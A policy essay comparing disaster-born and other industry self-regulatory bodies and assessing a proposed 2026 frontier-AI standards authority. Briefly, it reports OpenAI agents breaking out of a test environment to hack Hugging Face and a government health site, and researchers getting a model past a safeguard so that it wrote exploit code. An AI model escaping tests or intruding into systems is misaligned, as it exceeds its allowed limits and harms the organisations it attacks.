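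Precautions against a catastrophe can also sometimes be checked without waiting for one. Inspectors can place a suspicious order to find out whether a company screens for orders that could lead to a pandemic, much as the FTC sent a 14-year-old to buy a violent game. INPO's teams do something similar when they watch operators handle a simulated emergency. The key factor is whether a body can test the precautions, which varies among dangerous industries. These tests work best against dangers that somebody has already imagined.

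Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, give some support to the worry behind the narrower claim. They studied seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to design options for AI companies. Of their three designs with binding security standards, they thought certification by an industry consortium offered the weakest incentives to take part and would probably have more lenient rules, though firms may follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them. For a catastrophic risk, they propose a regime led by government. Weak incentives are a reason to look for stronger pressure, but that pressure can come from sources other than an accident.

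### The cases side by side

A fair comparison also needs some failed bodies that had no founding disaster, because picking only successes would repeat the mistake of the usual list of disaster-born bodies. The music label is one such failure, and a British programme on loot boxes is another. Instead of passing a law, the government asked the game industry to regulate itself, and the industry published its principles in 2023. The Royal Society (2025) reported research showing that the most popular iPhone games frequently broke them. *Research reveals “non-existent” enforcement of industry-led standards on loot boxes*, published by 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for children online, gives a similar account of the findings.

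| Body | Founding disaster? | Evidence of effect | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO (1979) | Yes | Mixed | Reactors' records improved greatly, but federal rules changed too and there are no outsiders to compare |
| Responsible Care, US (1988) | Yes | Mixed | Possibly fewer accidents, but no sign of less pollution |
| Center for Offshore Safety (2011) | Yes | Poor | Members supply the figures, and nobody has compared them with outsiders |
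| Bangladesh Accord (2013) | Yes | Good | Many more repairs than under the government's programme, with detailed public records |
| Bangladesh Alliance (2013) | Yes | Mixed | High repair figures, which labour groups disputed |
| ESRB (1994) | No | Good for shops, poor for loot-box labels | Shops refused children games far more often than music |
| NASD (1939) | Borderline | Poor | Real penalties, but no useful comparison and a serious failure in the 1990s |
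| Lloyd's Register (1760) | No | Poor | No useful comparison, and criticism of its early grades |
| Gene-synthesis consortium (2009) | No | Poor | Incomplete coverage, and no comparison with outsiders |
| US chemical distributors' code (1991) | No | Poor | Auditors and expulsions, but no study of spills |
| US music label (mid-1980s) | No | Poor | Shops still sold to 72% of children in 2009, though this fell to 47% by 2012 |
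| UK loot-box principles (2023) | No | Poor | Frequent violations |

INPO gets a lower grade than a video-game ratings board because the grades reflect the strength of the evidence, not the importance of the work. INPO may well have prevented more harm than all the other bodies combined, but its effect is much harder to prove.

There is good evidence of an effect for one of the five bodies with a founding disaster and for one of the six that clearly had none. These fractions are not success rates, because they depend on which cases were chosen. Several bodies were included because they are famous, and others because they test a claim or because they failed. Many of the poor grades also reflect a lack of research, and a body that nobody has studied may be working well.

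## Frontier AI in 2026: incidents, government pressure and the proposed industry body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing an industry body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the securities dealers' regulator. If it works, people will argue about whether it had a founding disaster, because the companies were planning it in the same months that AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. It is better to classify those incidents now, before anyone knows whether the body works and can adjust the definition of a founding disaster to fit the result.

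### Is frontier AI still "pre-accident"?

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and some unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. METR, a non-profit that investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had taken part. In June, another OpenAI model had broken into a section of an Australian government health website that held private files. OpenAI told the government in September through a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

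These were real intrusions, and people blamed the developers. But a founding disaster must also have killed many people or done great damage, or have led the authorities to take emergency steps because they feared it would. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's November summary, notes that the incidents leading developers had disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. Australia's government responded to the breach with a review and the promise of a law, which are serious steps but not emergency ones. The three companies may well cite Hugging Face when they launch their body, which would meet the requirement about the founders' stated reason but not the one about harm.

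The breach is closer to the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977, which did little harm but exposed a weakness. Nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island about it. The delay in telling Australia, whatever its cause, suggests that AI developers don't reliably pass on such news either.

Someone who thinks a disaster is necessary might point to a different event. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the US commerce secretary put both models under export controls, and Anthropic had to switch them off worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later. TechCentral reports that, by Anthropic's account, researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards simply by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. In one case the model wrote code that exploited a flaw.

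Here the authorities did take emergency steps, although no accident had happened. Like the reporter's order of smallpox DNA, the researchers' test caused alarm but hurt nobody, so it was not a founding disaster either.

By this definition, frontier AI was still pre-accident in early December 2026. A worse breach could change that any day, but the companies would have started planning before it.

### What came before what

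The developers already had an association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety research and standards, but it does not inspect its members or punish them. Most of the events that bear on a stronger body happened within six months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | OpenAI publishes a blueprint for federal AI law |
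| June | US export controls force Anthropic to switch off two models |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 15 September | OpenAI confirms that it is working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google |
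| 24 September | The Information reports their plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House safety commitment |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 3 December | The White House announces deadlines for the six companies |

News of the breach came two days after Hassabis's proposal, so it can't have prompted the proposal. The attack had begun on 11 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. TechCentral reports that Hassabis had also spent months briefing the Trump administration, other developers and European officials.

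He proposed a body that developers would fund and the federal government would back, with independent experts holding most of its board seats. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

The shutdown in June is a more likely prompt, and TechCentral calls it the crisis that inspired the plan. Other developers could see that Washington might do the same to them, and they had no published rules to follow. But if Hassabis spent months on briefings before mid-July, he probably began before the shutdown. Political pressure also preceded it. In the first week of June, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, a Republican and a Democrat in the House had a draft bill, and OpenAI published its blueprint, according to the Institute for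 Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

This is evidence that AI developers didn't need a disaster to start organising, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they will finish. Canada's chemical makers had also written down principles before Bhopal, but they turned them into a programme only afterwards. The Hugging Face breach could have a similar effect, although it was far less grave. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the planned authority, reports that the breach made the work more urgent. The three companies were already holding talks before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. This doesn't establish whether the talks began before the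 breach.

The AI companies' plan became one for self-regulation partly because the government had declined to regulate, whereas INPO's founders organised partly because they feared new rules. The AI companies first wanted a body with government involvement, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, 李 writes. By late September they planned to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

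The companies may ask for regulation because they believe their own warnings. They also have commercial reasons, since national rules would be more predictable than an overnight shutdown and could replace a growing number of state laws. OpenAI's blueprint would copy state requirements into federal law and stop the states from regulating separately. A bill that Anthropic drafted would also override some state laws. But Amodei's later proposal, published on 30 November, would let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

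The effects of government pressure and the incidents cannot be separated by their dates, because both have a common cause in model capability. As models become more capable, they get better at breaking out of tests, and officials and executives worry more about what the models could do. Danger may be a similar confounder in other industries. Without the Hugging Face breach, the companies might still have announced the same plan in September, or they might have given up when the executive order stalled.

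### Few firms, but in a race

Only a few companies build frontier models, which should make it easier for them to regulate one another. Six companies signed the White House commitment, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. In the earlier example of a $15 million precaution, each of six equal firms would get back about $16.7 million, so the precaution would still be worth taking.

But most nuclear utilities had local monopolies in 1979, while AI developers compete hard for customers. A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose sales to rivals that don't. Suppose each delay reduces the risk of a disaster, and that this reduction is worth $6 billion to an industry of six equal firms, or $1 billion to each. A firm that delays alone loses $2 billion in sales, so it ends up $1 billion worse off. If all six delay together, none loses customers to the others, so each might lose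 only $500 million while gaining $1 billion from each of the six delays. An agreement to delay would benefit them all greatly, but any firm that broke it could take customers from the other five, so they would need a way to check that everyone was complying.

Anthropic, acting on its own, postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (roughly, how well a model does what its developers intend). InfoCom reports that Amodei said no security incident was behind the decision. If so, Anthropic took a costly precaution without a disaster of its own, though after months of incidents across the industry. But one company's choice is not industry self-regulation, and it doesn't bind other developers.

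Developers seem to share a reputation. An OpenAI model broke into the Australian website, but the law that Australia's government promised on 10 November would cover every frontier developer operating there. A new regulator would enforce it with "significant penalties", according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Executives at other developers can see from this that OpenAI's lapses can expose them to regulation too.

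AI executives have not all drawn the conclusion that nuclear executives drew. Huang said in September that the prediction of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A company can also try to stand out as the safe one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may well spread good habits, but it gives a careful developer no reason to help a careless one, whereas INPO depended on well-run utilities caring about badly run ones.

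### The threat of legislation

Much of the legal pressure on American AI developers comes from the states, and Tam lists several of their laws in *United States*. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that California's governor released recommendations in November that would go further, by requiring independent testing during training and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

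The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

The White House has pushed in the opposite direction. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Sriram Krishnan, his senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in Congress by mid-September in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight, there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios article.

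The November elections made a federal law more likely, though perhaps not by as much as the results suggest. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But Congress needs two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override a president's veto, so if every member voted, a law that Trump opposed would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That is a lot, though some of the current bills have sponsors in both parties.

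Congress could also weaken the pressure on developers. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a proposed Frontier AI Act would override state AI laws for three years, a period that a Utah legislator called "a lifetime in AI". If Congress combined that provision with weak federal rules, developers would lose much of their reason to regulate themselves.

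An industry body can no longer prevent state laws that have already passed, so those laws give developers a different incentive. The body would save its members money only if state regulators accepted its audits as a way to comply, as the NRC accepted INPO's accreditation of training.

### Inspectors with limited access

Under the White House commitment, each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process. On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies only "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date, according to CNA (2026). The commitment does not make developers inspect one another, and a company that picks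 its own auditor can pick a lenient one, whereas a utility cannot choose its INPO inspectors.

The planned Standards Authority would come closer to common inspection. According to 李, it would support outside tests of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents and decide who qualified as an auditor. The companies had not decided whether the authority would also test models itself. Such tests give AI an advantage over nuclear power, where nobody can cause a meltdown to study it. But the Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so testers need safeguards too.

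OpenAI's first attempt to give outsiders access to its systems shows how much the terms of access matter. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI later announced that staff from four research organisations would become embedded assessors. They can examine some internal models and training processes and publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

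Several safety researchers thought this fell far short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow remits, only two of them seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, said that if an employee not on an approved list contacted its assessors, the assessors would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly walking back an "awkward overpromise".

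OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

Korbak may have a grievance, but Apollo's account of its own terms supports the criticism. The misconduct at Peach Bottom came to light through engineers who worked beside the operators every day. An assessor who can speak freely only to approved employees is much less likely to hear about similar misconduct. However, OpenAI's assessors can publish at least some of their findings, while INPO keeps its grades secret.

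### Penalties and insurance

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies have not said how the Standards Authority would punish a member that broke its rules. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, points out that comparable international bodies in banking and finance worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. Without such penalties, he says, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

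Expelling a developer would hurt it only if membership were worth a lot. Hassabis told Axios that developers would see being tested as prestigious because it would show that their models mattered. That prestige might persuade a developer to join, but it seems unlikely to persuade one to hold back a profitable model. Amodei has argued that a single company dropping its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

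In June the US government forced a company to take its models off the market overnight, but no law or agreement ties the use of this penalty to an industry standard. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the government could use it against any company "that becomes inconvenient". If a careful developer is as likely to face a shutdown as a careless one, the threat gives neither much reason to be careful.

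AI developers have no counterpart to NEIL, the nuclear owners' mutual insurer. No US law makes them insure against a catastrophe, so no insurer can stop a reckless developer from operating by refusing to cover it. Developers can still be sued, and Amodei's proposal would leave them liable for harm even if they had followed all the new rules. Nuclear utilities were in a similar position between 1975 and 1979, when a firm paid only after an accident. An AI disaster could cost a developer far more than the $5 million per reactor that utilities then risked. That might make developers more careful, but only if they expect to survive long enough to pay.

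### Rivals outside the body

Unlike INPO, the Standards Authority would start with large gaps in its coverage. 李 reports that its first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models, though it might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Anyone can download an open model, and no authority can recall it once its developer has published it.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu are also close to the frontier. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to their models too, but has not explained how an American body would make them take part. Competition from China makes a strict American law less likely, because Trump has argued that stronger rules could let China catch up.

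Some smaller developers see the plan as a threat. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but said the argument was about who drafts them, who has a say and whose interests they protect. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made a similar complaint about Amodei's plan for legislation, which he called "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but companies that build many small models cannot.

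The cartel complaint is reasonable, even though Gomez competes with the companies he is criticising and Sacks advises a president who is averse to regulation. It applies more to the September plan than to the one Hassabis published in July, which would exempt start-ups and academic systems, include open-source developers on the board and have the government back the body. Under the September plan, three of the largest developers are setting up the body that will decide which models need testing, with no government oversight.

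In November, Cohere also joined OpenAI, Anthropic and seven other companies in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The signatories agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems that go wrong. The call has no penalties, and for now it leaves developers in charge of the checks, according to Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global para la regulación*. The governments of the United States and China did not sign it.

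| Company | Planning the Standards Authority | Signed the White House commitment | Signed the Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes |

A developer that dislikes one of these arrangements can join another and still say it has made safety commitments. Meta, for example, has signed only the White House commitment, under which it will hire its own auditor.

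## What the corrected inference recommends for AI

AI developers can choose among several weak arrangements, so they would need a reason to accept a strong one. The record of other industries fits the view that only an accident can give them that reason, but it also fits three explanations in which something else could. If only an accident can, there is little point in designing a self-regulatory body for them now.

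| Why effective bodies seem to follow disasters | What to do about AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing else makes firms police one another | Legislate now, or have a design ready for after an accident |
| Disasters create a threat of legislation | Create the threat by other means |
| Dangerous industries often have a structure that suits a strong body | Supply what AI lacks: inspection rights, penalties, insurance, antitrust permission |
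| Writers mostly notice the bodies that follow disasters | Judge a proposed body by its design and ignore its origins |

All four could be partly true. The first already looks doubtful as a general rule, because video-game companies built an effective ratings board without a disaster. It might still hold for industries in which one accident could kill thousands, and that is the version that matters for AI.

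### If only a disaster will do

Even if that version is right, it applies only to firms policing one another. A government can inspect companies that would never inspect each other, so the claim is an argument for legislating now, before an accident. But laws may need disasters too. US drug approval became mandatory only after the sulfanilamide deaths, although the Air Commerce Act of 1926 owed more to the aviation industry's commercial hopes than to any disaster.

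If Congress won't act in time either, the remaining option is to have a design ready. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a bipartisan commission, with members from inside and outside government, to work out what the government's role should be. She cites as precedents the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001, only the second of which followed a catastrophe. She doesn't want to wait for an accident, but the commission's work would still be useful if Congress ignored it until one happened. Labour groups already had a draft of the Bangladesh Accord when Rana Plaza collapsed, which is partly why it was agreed so quickly.

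A plan can also fail even when many people want one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* recounts how the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the American version, the Baruch Plan, because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. A safety plan that the largest AI developers write for everyone else could raise the same suspicion.

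### Making the threat without an accident

The best model for creating a regulatory threat is the NRC's 1985 bargain with the nuclear utilities. The bargain combined a deadline with the prospect of a binding rule, and the NRC didn't need another accident to strike it.

The threat to AI developers is vaguer. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want heavy-handed regulation of AI, but that any bill must survive a presidential veto. He sees this as a chance for a light-touch law. For developers, then, a costly law is possible but not imminent.

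Legislators could also threaten to withhold something that developers want soon. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps raising more than $100 billion. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, proposes delaying such sales until Congress has set up licensing and independent safety tests. This would give developers little reason to regulate themselves, because a careful developer would wait as long as a careless one. In the earlier formula, self-regulation wouldn't change the chance of the penalty. A rule that let a company sell shares once it had passed an independent audit would work better.

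Another approach is to put legal force behind promises developers have already made. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the White House commitment needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* makes a similar argument about Hassabis's proposed standards body. Government support could replace a disaster by giving firms a continuing reason to keep their promises after public attention fades. Oversight has more evidence behind it than binding enforcement, because the plants that Short and Toffel studied kept their promises more often when regulators watched them closely.

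The main difficulty is that the commitment gives the government little to enforce. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the commitment sets no detailed standards for what an auditor must test, names no agency to supervise compliance and contains no penalties. The minimum standards the companies have promised by the end of January 2027 may fill part of that gap, but the companies will write those standards themselves.

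The Cato Institute is more favourable to the voluntary route. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the White House commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Developers have reason to keep a public promise, because they may lose customers if they break it and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. Voluntary standards can also change faster than a statute. If managers feel more bound by promises they have made freely, as Short and Toffel suggest, the voluntary route has a further advantage over a stricter one.

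The record of similar promises counts heavily against it. The American chemical industry's programme went more than a decade without compulsory outside checks and seems not to have reduced pollution. AI developers made a similar promise to President Biden in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write that pledge, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the government knew pledges alone would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. Trump overrode the order, so threats from the White House may also last only as long as the president who makes them is in office.

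### Supplying the missing structure

Trout proposes a mutual insurer for AI developers, like the one nuclear plant owners have. The law would require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of liability cover for named catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure and harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Insurers could not exclude these risks, and developers could not use their own insurance subsidiaries to meet the requirement. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover on this scale. He wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. The government would also threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price, if developers did not form one.

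This could replace a disaster because a developer could not lawfully operate without cover, so the insurer would have power over it from the first day. The premium would matter much less than the need for cover. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for smaller policies. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, or about $52 billion a year, so the premium would be less than half a per cent of its annual computing commitments.

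However, insurers have no AI catastrophes from which to learn whom to refuse. Trout reviewed how insurers had priced cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and concludes that they are competent with dangers they have recognised but fail "ruinously" with ones they never considered. He argues that an insurer can still require known precautions without knowing the exact risk, and that a government agency would struggle too. A mutual would have the further problem that its members could refuse to insure a rival and take its customers.

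*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies, independent of the industry, to set safety standards and audit developers every year. A developer that joined one of these bodies and passed its audits would be rewarded with protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it broke the rules or behaved recklessly.

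Expulsion could then be a serious threat before any accident, since a company can fear a ruinous lawsuit without having lost one. Ball thinks the protection is reasonable anyway, because the victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company. But he wants several bodies to compete for members, and developers might choose the one with the gentlest auditors. He relies on the government to prevent this by revoking the licence of a negligent body. As Thomas points out, every member would then lose its protection, which gives members a reason to police one another, though a much weaker one in a body with few members.

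Ball's reward, protection from lawsuits, also has little to do with the worst incidents of 2026. He would leave a developer liable if its model escaped from a test and harmed strangers, which is closer to what happened at Hugging Face. An auditor might still have caught the problem, but the reward would not have given OpenAI a reason to prevent it.

Under Thomas's plan, published in Lawfare, Congress would create an agency and require every company above some threshold of computing power, revenue or research spending to join one industry body, probably a strengthened Frontier Model Forum. The body could fine members, suspend their models and, in extreme cases, bar a company from operating. Minor rule changes would take effect at once, but the agency could reverse them.

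According to Thomas, developers cut corners because they fear losing customers and investors to rivals that do the same. If so, a law that bound all of them would remove the problem without an accident to frighten them first. The law would also let them agree on precautions without breaking antitrust rules. But a self-regulatory body with perhaps a dozen powerful members might end up serving those members, so Thomas would add independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers. FINRA's example is only partly reassuring, since Thomas reports that it created its whistleblower office in response to Bernie Madoff's fraud.

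The plan also needs an act of Congress. Thomas thinks a bargain is possible because the people who want federal rules to replace state laws need votes from those who want enforceable safety rules. A veto threat makes it harder to include real penalties in that bargain.

Some of the proposals conflict. Trout says that insurance works best when liability is strict and clear, whereas Ball would remove part of the liability. A developer with the protection Ball proposes would have less to insure against, and its insurer would have less reason to inspect it.

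### Judging the design

If fame explains the apparent link between founding disasters and effective self-regulation, a body's origin doesn't indicate how good it is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July, predicted that design choices would determine whether a regulator modelled on FINRA was effective.

In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks suggests a test for those choices. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The White House commitment does badly on this test because it sets out what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do, so nobody can show that a company has broken it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s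 ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

Experience in other industries suggests that a body's design is also an imperfect guide to its results. The looser of the two Bangladesh bodies reported at least as many repairs as the stricter one, and the NASD's real penalties didn't stop share dealers from keeping a wide gap between their buying and selling prices. A new AI body should therefore also collect evidence of its results. It could publish figures much more informative than a list of members, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards before and after an inspection, and the same rates for developers that stay outside.

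### Measures that don't depend on one explanation

Some measures make sense whichever explanation is right, while others would do harm if their supporters turned out to be wrong.

| Measure | Only a disaster works | Threat matters | Structure decides | Fame explains the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who can speak to any employee and publish findings | Yes, if the government sends them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
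| Compulsory incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A deadline, with a binding rule if developers miss it | Yes, because the rule takes over | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rule is sound |
| A draft law ready for use | Yes | Yes | Little use | Little use |
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | Partly | Partly | Yes | Depends on the design |
| Protection from lawsuits for members | No | Partly | Yes | Depends on the design |
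| Antitrust permission | No | Little use | Yes | Depends on the design |

The deadline is attractive because nobody has to settle first whether self-regulation needs a disaster. If developers can organise without one, they will meet the deadline and keep some control over the details. If they can't, the binding rule takes effect. A draft law helps because developers are more likely to believe the threat of regulation when the text already exists.

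Antitrust permission and protection from lawsuits are riskier, because the public gives something up at the start. If developers won't police one another until after a disaster, victims would lose their right to sue, or customers would face a cartel, without getting any safety in return. A government that offers these rewards should either wait until inspectors have confirmed that the self-regulatory body works or make the rewards expire unless renewed.

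### Two errors

The first error is to dismiss all self-regulation that precedes an accident. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" after the White House meeting, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). That's a fair response to a commitment with no penalties, but applying it as a general rule would also mean rejecting a body with inspectors, a deadline and a regulator's backing.

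A self-regulatory body can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. Suppose it would cost $100 million a year and have a 15 per cent chance of preventing $2 billion of harm a year. The expected benefit is $300 million a year, three times the cost. But suppose the body's existence also lowers the chance of passing a law by 10 percentage points, and that law would prevent $5 billion of harm a year. The expected loss is then $500 million a year, and the attempt does more harm than good. Opponents of early self-regulation should therefore worry more that legislators will treat it as a substitute for a law than that it will fail.

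The second error is to trust a body because it follows an accident. If an AI model caused a serious accident in 2027 and the planned Standards Authority then announced tougher rules, many people would compare it to INPO. They could just as easily compare it to the Center for Offshore Safety, which the oil industry set up inside its own trade association after Deepwater Horizon. This error could do more harm than the first, because legislators are most willing to act just after an accident, and an impressive new body could persuade them that they don't need to.

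### An accident with no aftermath

All the evidence comes from disasters after which the industry, the government and the public could still respond. Some people, including the heads of several AI companies, think an AI accident could be far worse, perhaps bad enough to end human civilisation. If they are right, it would be too late to set up a self-regulatory body after the accident, even with a design ready.

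Insurance and lawsuits have a similar problem. The Common Dreams piece on share sales argues that they depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody can pay for a catastrophic or existential harm. Suppose an accident that would do $100 trillion of damage has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $100 billion a year, but an insurer that has promised to pay at most $2 billion expects to lose only $2 million. It would therefore spend at most roughly $2 million a year on preventing the accident. Trout replies that raising the limit beyond some point would probably not make anyone much more careful. He may be right where the same precautions prevent both moderate and extreme accidents, but some extreme accidents may need different precautions.

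A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety for AI than for reactors, because an industry that could cause an unsurvivable accident will have no such accident on its record until it is too late to learn from it. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without an accident would still be about 90 per cent (0.99¹⁰).

Evidence from other industries is still useful despite this objection. Firms free-ride, resist inspectors and respond to deadlines before an accident, however large it turns out to be, so the evidence on those habits from the nuclear and chemical industries probably still applies. The slow improvement after an accident may not carry over to AI. INPO was more than eight years old before it helped remove a utility's chief executive, and an AI body might not have that long to become strong.

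Smaller accidents might provide a warning before a disaster. Anthropic and OpenAI are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report that Common Dreams cites, though many may be trivial. A body that collected and compared them could learn a good deal without a disaster. But a warning helps only if someone passes it on, and nobody did after the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. A moderate accident could even mislead people. After a cyber attack, for instance, developers might build excellent defences against hacking and pay little attention to models that help someone design a virus.

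The possibility of an unsurvivable accident therefore strengthens the case for testing models before release and giving someone the legal power to stop them. Such a system will sometimes stop a harmless model, and people who think an extreme accident very unlikely will not think the added safety justifies those mistakes. The export controls on Anthropic in June showed that the US government can already stop a model without waiting for a disaster. A licensing law would have to specify which test results justify an order to stop a model and what the developer must do to get it lifted.
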